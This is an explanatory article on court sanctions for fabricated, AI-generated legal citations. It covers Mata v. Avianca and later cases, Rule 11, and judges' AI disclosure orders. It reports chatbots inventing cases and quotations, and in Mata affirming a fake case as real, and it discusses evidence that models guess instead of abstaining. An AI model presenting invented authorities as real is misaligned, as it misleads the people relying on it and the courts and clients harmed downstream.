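# Court Sanctions for AI-Fabricated Citations and What They Show About Accountability for AI Output

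## What a court citation is for, and who answers for it

A fabricated citation is a reference in a court filing to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?* that these were rare before large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came into use in legal work. They are now routine. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and courts in the United States and abroad have since had to decide repeatedly who answers for such filings. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that by October 2026 one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (false content that a model presents as fact), 1,264 of them from that year.

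These cases matter beyond the legal profession because few other uses of AI leave such an open record. The filing is usually public, anyone with access to a legal database can check the citation, and a federal judge who imposes a sanction under the main sanctions rule must describe the conduct and give reasons.

### How a citation works

Courts in common-law countries, including England and the United States, decide disputes partly by following earlier decisions. An earlier decision on similar facts and law is a precedent. According to *Precedent*, from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, it will ordinarily govern the later case unless a party shows that it was wrong or that it differed in some significant way. Lower courts have less freedom to depart from a higher court's precedents. In *Hutto v. Davis* (1982), quoted by FindLaw, the U.S. Supreme Court told lower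 federal courts to follow its precedents "no matter how misguided" they might think them. So a lawyer who cites a higher court's ruling is telling the judge what the judge must do.

A citation gives the location of a court decision. William & Mary Law School's *How to Find a Case with the Citation* uses the example *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954). The case is named after its parties. "U.S." stands for *United States Reports*, one of the series of printed volumes, known as reporters, that collect court decisions. The case begins on page 483 of volume 347, and the court decided it in 1954. A second page number, called a pinpoint or "pincite", directs the reader to the relevant passage. Decisions not published in a printed volume often have a number from a commercial database such as Westlaw instead.

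A judge or clerk can look up a real citation in a database and find the opinion almost at once. A false citation takes longer to check, because a search might also find nothing due to a typing error, an obscure court or a gap in the database, and the reader has to rule these out before concluding that the case does not exist.

### Why language models invent citations

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that this training would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the text were true. Their argument turns the model into a judge of validity. Suppose a test made up half of true statements and half of plausible errors, and count the model as accepting a statement whenever it gives that statement more than a certain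 probability. Then

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The two subtracted terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and training has gone well. A birthday is the standard example: there are 364 wrong dates for each right one and no pattern from which to work out the right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely miss a country's capital, which the text repeats many times.

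Legal citations seem to combine a regular format, which a model learns easily, with numbers it can't infer from the subject of the case. Nothing about school segregation implies that *Brown* is in volume 347 at page 483. Thousands of documents repeat that citation, but a minor trial-court ruling may appear once or not at all. A model can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist.

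Later training is supposed to remove such errors but has not fully done so, and Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on grading. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. If tests deducted *L* points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 75% for a three-point penalty and zero for no penalty. Lawyers face a steep penalty for errors, but the developers of the tools they use have mostly selected models using tests that don't penalize wrong answers.

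Demir looked for the same habit in law, using a test in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and picks which of several holdings (legal points a case decided) the cited case stands for. In 1,670 items, Demir removed the correct holding and made "none of these" the right answer. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the range is weak evidence about the strongest systems. The theory also doesn't make invention inevitable, because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, a model can abstain when it is unsure.

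### What can be wrong with a citation

The most obvious error is citing a case that does not exist. In one of several examples that Liu and colleagues take from real filings, a self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which is not a real case.

Sometimes the case name and the reference do not match. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a lawyer in Pennsylvania cited a state appeal decision, "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.", with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York. A quick search for that number returns a real opinion, so a careless checker might not notice that it is the wrong case.

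A false quotation attributes invented words to a real decision. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive* quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, on courts' power to punish bad-faith litigation. *Chambers* is about that power, but the quoted words are not in it.

The hardest error to catch is a citation to a real case that does not support the claim. A defence lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* wrote that *Blackwell v. Eskin* required a defamation plaintiff to show the precise content and origin of the allegedly defamatory statements, but the decision does not address this. The mismatch can be much subtler. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, imagine someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks how long they have to appeal. An answer of 30 days could cite a real rule on civil appeals, but the next paragraph of that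 rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

Checking that a case exists does not catch this last kind, which is common. By Demir's count, 933 of the 2,203 tracked matters involve a real authority cited for something it does not support. It is also weaker evidence of AI use. Lawyers overstated their cases long before chatbots, and the checking software that Liu and colleagues built found citation errors in briefs that predate language models. A citation to a nonexistent case, with a plausible name and a full reference, is much harder to explain without AI.

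### Rule 11, step by step

Federal civil courts in the United States police careless filings mainly through Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Many states have a similar rule, and the wording of Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02* is nearly identical to the federal one.

Rule 11 requires at least one lawyer in the case to sign every pleading, motion and other paper, and a party without a lawyer to sign personally (U.S. Code, 2022). Whoever presents the paper certifies that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law, and that its factual claims and denials have a basis. An invented case fails the second requirement because it is not existing law. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign without considering what their signature means.

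The certificate promises belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", not that everything in the paper is correct. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that until 1983 courts asked whether the signer had acted in bad faith, and they rarely punished anyone. The test is now objective, and the official notes to the rule reject any "empty-head pure-heart" justification for frivolous arguments. Under the notes, judges should still avoid hindsight and consider circumstances such as how much time the signer had and whether the signer depended on another lawyer. Few of these allowances help someone who has cited a fictitious case, because looking up a case takes so little work. According to the notes, the signer also cannot delegate this responsibility. Self-represented litigants face the same standard, though judges have some discretion to allow for their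 circumstances.

Enforcement can start with the opponent or with the judge, and the choice affects who gets paid.

An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the signer with a separate motion describing the offending conduct, then wait 21 days. If the signer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion with the court. Lawyers call this the safe harbour. If the signer does nothing, the opponent can file the motion, and the judge may make a fee award, which orders the signer to pay the other side's reasonable legal costs directly resulting from the violation.

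A judge who acts on their own initiative issues an order to show cause, which requires the signer to explain why the conduct did not break the rule. No safe harbour applies, although under the notes the judge should give credit for a prompt correction. Any money must be paid to the court as a penalty, and the judge cannot impose a monetary penalty if the parties settled or voluntarily dismissed the claims before the order was issued.

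On either route, the sanction may go no further than needed to deter the signer and others in the same position. It need not be money; a judge can reprimand the signer, order training, strike the paper or refer the matter to disciplinary authorities. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, a law firm shares responsibility for a violation by its partner, associate or employee. The notes justify this default on the ground that the firm could have corrected the problem during the 21 days, but that reasoning is weaker where the judge acted without warning.

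These rules fit fabricated citations rather badly. After an opponent has spent a day searching for a case that never existed, the signer may withdraw the citation on day 20 and owe nothing under the rule. The judge can act at once but cannot use Rule 11 to make the signer repay the opponent. Some federal appeals courts add another obstacle. In *In Re Pennie & Edmonds LLP* (2003), the Second Circuit required actual bad faith where a judge had started the proceedings and the lawyer had no chance to withdraw the document. Rodriguez, who wants the rule amended, finds little support for that standard in the rule's text or recent history. Rodriguez also notes that judges who applied it have spared lawyers who did not know the cases they cited were fictitious.

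### Inherent power and professional discipline

Besides Rule 11, a federal statute, section 1927, lets a judge charge a lawyer with the excess costs of multiplying proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". Courts also have an inherent power, not based on any particular rule, to punish abuse of their own process. This power covers conduct that involves no signed paper, and a judge can use it to make the offender pay the opponent's fees. But the judge must generally find bad faith, meaning misconduct that was knowing or deliberately blind. Carelessness, which is enough for Rule 11 in its ordinary form, is usually not enough here. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, *Chambers*, the decision misquoted in *Harris*, warned judges against using inherent power where a rule would be adequate.

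Professional discipline is separate from court sanctions. State authorities license lawyers and can reprimand, suspend or disbar them under conduct rules mostly based on the American Bar Association's model. The duty of competence requires the knowledge and preparation reasonably needed for the work, including an understanding of the risks of relevant technology. The duty of candour forbids knowingly making a false statement of law to a court or leaving one uncorrected. The duty of supervision requires partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and non-lawyer assistants meet the same standards. A lawyer who cites a fictitious case believing it is real has probably breached the duty of competence but not the duty of candour. If the lawyer later learns the truth and says nothing, that breaches the duty of candour too.

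### Where the loss can fall

A fabricated citation can harm people even when no judge imposes a sanction. The signer, the lawyer or self-represented person whose signature vouches for the paper, may pay a fine or lose a reputation. The client may lose an argument that a real case would have supported. Rule 11 protects a represented client from paying money for a lawyer's bad legal argument, but it does not prevent dismissal of the client's claim. A client who personally signs a paper also takes on the duty of inquiry, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Business Guides* in 1991. The opponent pays a lawyer to look for cases that do not exist. The institution, whether a law firm, a prosecutor's office or a court, may have had no system for checking citations. The public pays for the judge's time and bears the consequences if a ruling relies on a false precedent.

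Rule 11 allows sanctions against "any attorney, law firm, or party", and the vendor, the company that makes or sells the AI tool, is ordinarily none of these. Anyone who wants to make the vendor bear part of the loss has to find another legal route.

Because courts have divided these losses differently, their decisions offer something like a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control expose similar groups to different treatments and the researcher compares the outcomes. The textbook case is John Snow's work on cholera in London in the 1850s. Two companies supplied water to houses on the same streets. One had moved its intake to a cleaner stretch of the Thames, and the other's customers died at a far higher rate. The court decisions are partly similar, since judges facing similar filings in the same months adopted different rules and penalties. But nobody assigned those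 rules at random, and a judge who had just seen a fabricated citation was perhaps more likely to adopt one, which could make the rule look like a cause of fabrications. The tools, the number of people using them and how closely their opponents checked filings all changed over the same years. Any count of cases also includes only the fabrications that someone caught.

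## 2023: Mata v. Avianca makes the signing lawyer responsible

Mata v. Avianca, the case that brought fabricated citations to wide attention, began as an ordinary injury claim. Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart struck his left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He sued in a New York state court in February 2022, and the airline moved the case to the federal court in Manhattan, where Judge P. Kevin Castel heard it. In January 2023 Avianca asked for dismissal because Mata had sued about two and a half years after the flight, and the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue.

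Mata's lawyers argued that Avianca's bankruptcy, which had paused lawsuits against the airline, had also paused the deadline for suing it. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about 30 years' experience at the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, did the research. Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) that the firm worked mainly in state courts and had limited access to federal cases through its research subscription. Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from his family and the press and thought it was a kind of super search engine. He first told it to "argue" that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline. When he later used prompts such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", the chatbot, Castel wrote, "complied by making them up".

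Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven. LoDuca passed their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither of them withdrew the brief. Castel also searched for the cases without success, and on April 11 and 12 he ordered LoDuca to produce nine decisions. LoDuca got an extra week by telling the court that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away.

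On April 25 LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. It attached eight of the nine decisions, six of which ChatGPT had invented. One of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as Susan Varghese's claim over a death, turns into Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Another, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent. Castel issued an order to show cause on May 4, and on May 25 Schwartz admitted for the first time that the cases had come from ChatGPT.

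Accounts of *Mata* give different numbers of fake cases because they count at different stages of the case. Avianca questioned seven, the court asked for nine, and the lawyers admitted that six did not exist. The lawyers never produced the ninth decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. It shares its name with a real Supreme Court case, but its citation leads to an unrelated dispute.

Close to 70 people attended the June 8 hearing, according to *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (Weiser and Schweber, 2023), which also reported Schwartz's plea that he had been "duped by ChatGPT". Schwartz also said under oath that he had looked for the full *Varghese* decision and could not find it.

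On June 22 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a single $5,000 penalty to the court. They also had to send the sanctions ruling, with a letter, to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion. Castel did not order an apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". He dismissed Mata's claim the same day because it was filed too late. The lawyers' misconduct did not affect that decision, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Update on the ChatGPT Case* (2023).

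### What the lawyers did wrong

Castel wrote that lawyers are gatekeepers who must make sure that whatever they file with the court is accurate. Using AI was not itself a violation. He noted that good lawyers get help from junior colleagues and databases, and he saw "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool as well.

Castel could sanction the lawyers for failing at that job only if they had acted in bad faith, a Second Circuit requirement that applied because Avianca had not asked for sanctions. He found bad faith through conscious avoidance, a doctrine that criminal courts also use. It allows a judge to treat someone as knowing a fact if they were aware of a high probability that it was true and deliberately avoided confirming it, unless they actually believed it was false. Someone who was "merely negligent, foolish or mistaken" does not meet the test.

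Schwartz met that standard by April 25. He had read Avianca's reply, he understood from the court's orders that the judge could not find the cases either, and he had searched for *Varghese* and *Zicherman* and failed to find them. He said he had assumed that the cases were unpublished or hard to access. That was a poor explanation for *Varghese*, which had a citation to a printed reporter. He also told the court that ChatGPT "supplemented" his research, but conceded at the hearing that it was his research.

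The doctrine applies less clearly to LoDuca, who had not read Avianca's reply and so may not have been aware of a high probability that the cases were fake. Castel treated LoDuca's failure to read the reply as avoidance in itself, and the lie about the vacation as further evidence. He also held that a poor check might be merely unreasonable, but that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing the March brief without checking it at all, especially since he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with this area of federal law.

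Seyfarth was mostly right to conclude that the lawyers got into trouble for the cover-up, not for using AI or being careless. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April. But his finding about LoDuca's signature on the March brief did not depend on anything that happened afterwards, whereas he based his finding of bad faith against Schwartz on the April affidavit and later untruths. So on the original brief, the judge's findings were harsher on the lawyer who had signed it without checking than on the one who had used ChatGPT.

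Schwartz had not signed the brief, but Rule 11 also covers a lawyer who "is responsible for the violation". The firm was liable too, because it could not point to any exceptional circumstances. Responsibility still starts with the lawyer who signs a filing, who answers for its contents no matter which tool or colleague produced the text.

### Why ChatGPT's maker was absent

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had no part in the proceedings. Castel's orders to show cause named only the two lawyers and their firm. OpenAI had certified nothing to the court, so Rule 11 did not apply to it, and no one asked it for money. Avianca's lawyers did not seek their costs, so the airline's side bore the expense of looking for cases that did not exist.

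The court considered ChatGPT's answers only as evidence of what the lawyers knew, and they did not help the lawyers. Schwartz submitted screenshots in which the chatbot replied that *Varghese* was real. He first presented them as proof that it had misled him, but later said he had already suspected the case was fake when he asked. Judge Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith. According to Seyfarth, he also remarked at the hearing that ChatGPT had done exactly what Schwartz asked, by supplying cases for the argument he wanted to make. This seems generous to the product, since a lawyer who asks for case law is asking for real cases. The ruling did not clear OpenAI of fault, since nobody had asked the court to decide that question.

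### Three early tests of the rule

Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer licensed in 2021, was drafting a motion to set aside a $31,350 judgment against a client. He had never drafted one before. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Stipulation to Discipline Pursuant to C.R.C.P. 242.19* (2023), an agreed statement of facts, records that he added cases from ChatGPT to "bolster" the draft. He had tried the tool before and checked its answers, but this time he read none of the cases. He sent the draft to his paralegal and his acting supervisor on May 1 and filed it on the evening of May 4.

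The next morning, about an hour before the hearing, he texted the paralegal: "I think all of my case cites from ChatGPT are garbage". The paralegal asked whether he would withdraw the motion, and he replied that he had no idea what to do. At the hearing, he did not mention the problem until the judge raised it, and then he blamed a legal intern. He told the truth in an affidavit six days later.

The stipulation separates negligence from knowing misconduct more clearly than *Mata* does. Crabill was negligent in relying on ChatGPT, and the American Bar Association's standards for discipline generally recommend an admonition for an isolated act of negligence that does little or no harm. He acted knowingly when he left the motion in place and lied about the intern, for which the standards recommend suspension. In *People v. Zachariah C. Crabill* (2023), the Colorado Presiding Disciplinary Judge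 suspended him for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest stayed if he completed two years' probation. Inexperience, remorse and recent deaths in his family counted in his favour.

In *United States v. Cohen*, a lawyer made a similar mistake but did not lie about it. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, wanted an early end to the court supervision that followed his prison sentence. In November 2023 his lawyer, David Schwartz (not the Schwartz in *Mata*), filed a motion citing three appeal decisions that did not exist. Cohen had got them from Google's chatbot, Bard, and emailed them to Schwartz. Schwartz believed they came from E. Danya Perry, an experienced trial lawyer who had commented on an earlier draft, and did not check them. The prosecutors did not notice the false citations either. After Perry joined the defence, she told the court that she could not verify the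 cases.

Furman (2024), in *United States v. Cohen*, called the citations "embarrassing and certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent", but imposed no sanction. Because the judge had raised the issue himself, he could impose sanctions only for bad faith, and he accepted that Cohen's lawyer, Schwartz, had made an honest mistake about where the cases came from. He did not sanction Cohen either. Cohen had been disbarred and was now a client, entitled to trust his lawyer to check the cases.

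This is hard to reconcile fully with *Mata*, where Castel treated signing without any inquiry as bad faith in itself. David Schwartz had made no inquiry into the cases either. The best distinction is probably what each lawyer knew about his source. LoDuca knew that the colleague he relied on was out of his depth, while David Schwartz thought he was relying on a specialist with a strong reputation. Even so, *Cohen* clearly illustrates Rodriguez's objection to the bad-faith requirement, because the signer was responsible for checking the cases, did not check them, and faced no sanction.

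In a footnote, Furman found it surprising that Cohen took Bard for a "super-charged search engine", citing press coverage and Google's on-screen warnings that Bard's answers might be wrong. The warnings therefore counted mildly against the user, and, as in *Mata*, nobody asked whether they were adequate.

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit went further in explaining what checking involves. Jae Lee, a lawyer appealing the dismissal of her client's suit, filed a reply brief that cited only two court decisions. The judges could not find one of them and asked for a copy, which Lee said she could not supply. She had searched at length for a case on workers' compensation, found nothing, and turned to ChatGPT. Steven Schwartz had likewise called ChatGPT his "last resort". A lawyer who has searched the proper sources without success has more reason than most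 to doubt a fitting case that ChatGPT then supplies.

Lee suggested that the court might advise lawyers to be careful with the new technology. The judges answered that a licensed lawyer did not need a special rule to know that submissions must be accurate. At the very least, Rule 11 requires lawyers to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they rely on. The flexible standard of reasonable inquiry therefore has a fixed minimum, which David Schwartz would not have met. The Second Circuit referred Lee to its Grievance Panel for investigation and told her to give her client the ruling, translated into Korean if necessary. It did not fine her or find bad faith. A judge's practice rules in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York later cited *Park* for the position that lawyers may use ChatGPT but risk sanctions if they file its output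 without due care.

All four clients lost, and the courts gave reasons unrelated to the fake citations. Mata had sued too late, and Crabill's client had no adequate excuse for missing the original motion. Park had repeatedly disobeyed court orders to hand over evidence. Cohen had testified that he lied to a judge when he pleaded guilty, and Furman said he did not hold the citations against Cohen's request.

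### The belief that publicity would be enough

In the summer of 2023, it was reasonable to expect *Mata* to largely solve the problem it had exposed. Stephen Gillers, who teaches legal ethics at New York University, told Weiser and Schweber that the worldwide publicity had a "silver lining in the form of deterrence". Counsel for the lawyers argued that their clients had already "suffered enough" from the publicity. Castel still imposed a penalty, but he took the publicity into account and thought the lawyers were unlikely to offend again.

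In *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) argued that lawyers already faced Rule 11 sanctions, professional discipline and public humiliation for filing fabricated citations. They found it hard to see what an individual judge's order about AI would add if those penalties did not deter lawyers. Some judges disagreed, and one in Texas issued the first such order three days after *The New York Times* reported on *Mata*.

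Crabill's case can't show whether publicity worked, because he filed his motion on the day Castel issued the first order to show cause, more than three weeks before that report. The other two lawyers had plenty of time to hear of *Mata*. Lee filed the final version of her brief in September 2023, eleven weeks after the sanctions, and David Schwartz filed Cohen's motion in November, in the same federal court that had sanctioned Mata's lawyers. An item on *Park* in a New York State Bar Association newsletter began, "I thought we learned our lesson the first time" (NYSBA, 2024). *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called *Park* the thirteenth such case its author had seen in a year.

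Thirteen is a small, informal count, and it leaves out lawyers who checked their citations because they had read about *Mata*. It does show that publicity had not ended the problem, and *Cohen* suggests one reason. Cohen said he had not realised that Bard, like ChatGPT, could produce convincing citations to cases that did not exist. David Schwartz thought the cases had come from a colleague and did not know that a chatbot was involved, so news about ChatGPT was of little use to him.

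## 2023 to 2026: standing orders, disclosure rules and statewide rules

On May 30, 2023, before the lawyers in *Mata* had their hearing, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas issued a standing order, an instruction that applies to every case before a judge. It required everyone who appeared before him, with or without a lawyer, to file a certificate stating either that "no portion of any filing will be drafted by generative artificial intelligence" or that a human being would check any AI-drafted language using printed reporters or traditional legal databases. Signers also had to confirm that they understood their responsibility under Rule 11, and Starr would strike the filings of anyone who did not.

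Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, of the same court, justified a similar order by writing that AI platforms make up quotations and citations, and that lawyers, unlike the people who program these systems, swear an oath to uphold the law. Yeary quotes his reasons in an April 2026 survey for the Drug and Device Law blog.

Three more federal judges issued AI orders within ten days of Starr's. By the end of 2025, at least 300 judges had adopted one, according to National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025). Judges often copied each other. Strickland's *Standing Order Establishing Disclosure and Certification Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* in New Mexico has almost word for word the same requirement as Palk's *Disclosure and Certification Requirements* in Oklahoma. The orders still vary a lot, but nearly all do at least one of four things: ban AI, make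 filers disclose its use, make them certify that someone checked the result, or remind them of existing duties.

### Four designs

*Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, issued by Judge Boyko in Ohio, bars lawyers and self-represented parties from using AI "in the preparation of any filing". Penalties range from striking the filing to dismissing the lawsuit. Anyone in the case who discovers AI use in a filing must tell the court immediately. Rule 11 applies only when something is wrong with the filing, but under a ban, using AI is itself a violation, even if every citation is correct.

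A ban mostly burdens people who use AI carefully, and it burdens some of them more than others. Judge Boyko's order exempts information from Google and from legal search engines such as Westlaw. Grossman, Grimm and Brown noted in 2023 that many legal databases already had AI features, and they expected most search engines to build in language models soon. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription may therefore get AI help that the order forbids a self-represented litigant to get from a free chatbot.

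The Western District of North Carolina adopted a court-wide ban on AI research in June 2024, according to Boysen's *North Carolina's Western District Issues AI Standing Order* (2024). Filers must certify that they did no research with AI, apart from AI built into traditional research tools, and that a lawyer or paralegal checked every statement and citation. Judge Sharon Coleman in Illinois has a narrower ban, which forbids using AI to "draft memoranda". National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) points out that a lawyer could comply with this rule and still get fake cases from a chatbot, then write the memorandum by hand.

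Disclosure rules allow AI but require filers to report its use. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois required filers to name "the specific AI tool and the manner in which it was used". Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade was more worried about confidentiality, and required filers to identify the passages AI had drafted and certify that the program had not exposed anyone's confidential business information. Starr's district later required briefs to disclose the use of generative AI on the first page, under a separate heading. Magistrate Judge Kang in California goes further than most, requiring filers to identify their tools, keep records of the AI-drafted text, and keep their prompts to show that they protected confidential material.

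Someone who files an accurate brief without disclosing that they used AI breaks a disclosure rule, but not Rule 11. Falsely denying AI use also gives the judge evidence of dishonesty. Yeary advises litigators to read their opponents' certifications carefully, because they may help support a Rule 11 motion.

Disclosure rules place a burden only on filers who know they used AI. They don't cover people like David Schwartz in *Cohen*, who thought a colleague had found the cases and so could honestly have disclosed no AI use. Disclosure alone also doesn't ensure that anyone looks up the cited cases.

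Certification rules are more specific than Rule 11. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania ordered anyone who used AI in a filing to certify that every citation "has been verified as accurate". Judges Strickland and Palk require filers who used AI to name the tool and certify that they checked whatever it drafted, including the citations. Judge Cronan in New York requires a detailed description of the steps filers took to check the work. Under these rules, the judge has to decide only whether the signer did the checking described in the certificate, not how much inquiry was reasonable.

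This could matter most in courts where judges must find bad faith before imposing Rule 11 sanctions on their own initiative. Someone who certifies a check that never happened has usually told the court something they know is false. But most of these certificates apply only to people who used AI, so they would not have applied to David Schwartz either. A certificate would cover a signer in his position only if it applied to every citation in every filing, as North Carolina's does.

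*Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) requires a disclosure even from people who did not use AI. Every filing in this Colorado judge's cases must include a statement of whether generative AI was used, signed by everyone who helped draft the filing. If they used AI, they must certify that a human reviewed the AI-drafted language and that the cited authorities are real. If a filing lacks the statement, Wang may strike it without considering its substance, but the filer can submit it again.

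Some judges only remind filers of their existing duties. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, told filers in its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense". Magistrate Judge van Keulen in California treats a signature as confirmation that the signer personally checked any AI-generated content. These reminders create no new violation under Rule 11 and require no paperwork. Their value depends on how many of the filers who read them did not already know their duties.

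### Objections and retreats

Grossman, Grimm and Brown thought the early orders mostly repeated Rule 11 and were too vague. Baylson's covered "Artificial Intelligence" in general, which left unclear whether a lawyer had to disclose using Grammarly to tidy up a paragraph, or a legal database that uses AI to interpret a search but can't invent a case. Ballard Spahr (2024), a law firm that compared the orders early on, found that one judge required disclosure of any AI tool used for "research and/or drafting", while Vaden's order applied only to text drafted with generative AI. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find cases and then wrote the brief unaided would have to tell the first judge but not Vaden.

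They also worried about discouraging useful work. Lawyers are already cautious about technology, and people who can't afford a lawyer may have the most to gain from a chatbot that helps them draft a complaint. Lawyers who have to explain how they used AI could also reveal part of their strategy, which the work-product doctrine normally protects from the other side.

The main reply is that people can't guard against a risk they don't know about. Steven Schwartz and Michael Cohen both thought a chatbot was a kind of search engine, and an order that mentions invented cases might have corrected them. A filer who has signed a certificate about AI also can't plausibly claim ignorance of the problem later. Grossman, Grimm and Brown accepted part of this. They saw no harm in warnings, recommended public notices on court websites, and would have let judges require self-represented litigants to disclose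 AI help. If a court wanted binding requirements, they preferred one rule for the whole court, adopted after public comment.

I think their redundancy argument is strongest for lawyers, who already have to know Rule 11 and read what they cite.

It is weaker for people without a lawyer, who may never have heard of the rule. In *Berg v. United Airlines*, an October 2025 case before Judge Wang summarised by Ropes & Gray, a self-represented plaintiff kept filing inaccurate citations. The court found that the plaintiff had violated both Rule 11 and the judge's practice standards, and warned the plaintiff about any future filing that cited invented authority. The practice standards had put the court's expectations about AI in writing, but the citations would have violated Rule 11 without them.

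Some courts came to agree with the critics. Fuentes withdrew his order after about a year because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed adding a sentence to the certificate in which lawyers already confirm a brief's typeface and length. Like Starr's order, the proposal would have required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI for drafting or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy and approved it. Bloomberg Law reported that this would have been the first such rule for a whole federal circuit.

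The public comments were largely negative, according to eDiscovery Today's *Generative AI Certification Rule* (2024). An article in The Texas Lawbook called the proposal well-intentioned but largely redundant, and warned of satellite litigation, meaning side disputes about the certificate rather than the case. In June 2024 the court dropped the proposed rule and issued its reminder instead. Grimm, a retired federal judge, called this a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*.

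The American Bar Association took a similar approach the next month. Its Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory, explained how lawyers' existing duties, including competence, confidentiality, candour and supervision, apply to generative AI.

Other courts kept adopting AI rules. North Carolina's ban came in the same month as the Fifth Circuit's retreat, and Martinson (2025), in *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*, found federal judges still adding certification requirements a year later. The federal courts in Nebraska and Hawaii adopted district-wide rules that require both disclosure and verification. The Illinois Supreme Court advised judges not to require disclosure, but the advice was not binding and several judges in the state required it anyway. In May 2026, two trial judges in Colorado County, Texas, issued an order threatening violators with "death penalty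 sanctions", a Texas term for sanctions that effectively end a party's case (Old and Crawford, 2026).

### The compelled-speech challenge

In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, the plaintiff challenged Wang's order, arguing that it forced him to speak in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, encroached on work product, and amounted to legislating from the bench. On April 17, 2026, Wang rejected all of these arguments in one sentence, calling them "without merit."

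That decision is weak authority because a trial judge upheld her own order without giving reasons, and it doesn't bind other judges. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) makes the argument she omitted. Courts already make filers state how many words a brief contains, when they served it on the other side, and who paid for a brief from an outside group. Judges also restrict what lawyers can say in a courtroom, where free-speech rights are very limited.

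The comparison with a word count answers the First Amendment claim fairly well. It is a weaker answer to the work-product claim, because an AI disclosure describes how someone prepared the document, while a word count describes only the finished text. However, Wang's order requires little detail. One of its sample certificates names ChatGPT and states that the client agreed to its use, but reveals nothing about the prompts. A lawyer would have a stronger work-product claim against an order like Kang's, which covers records of prompts.

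### From the tool to the result

On May 28, 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the statewide rule on signatures (*In re*, 2026). Several of the state's judicial circuits had recently adopted their own AI orders, which the chief justice described as reasonable but a "patchwork". The text of the amended rule does not mention AI, but anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

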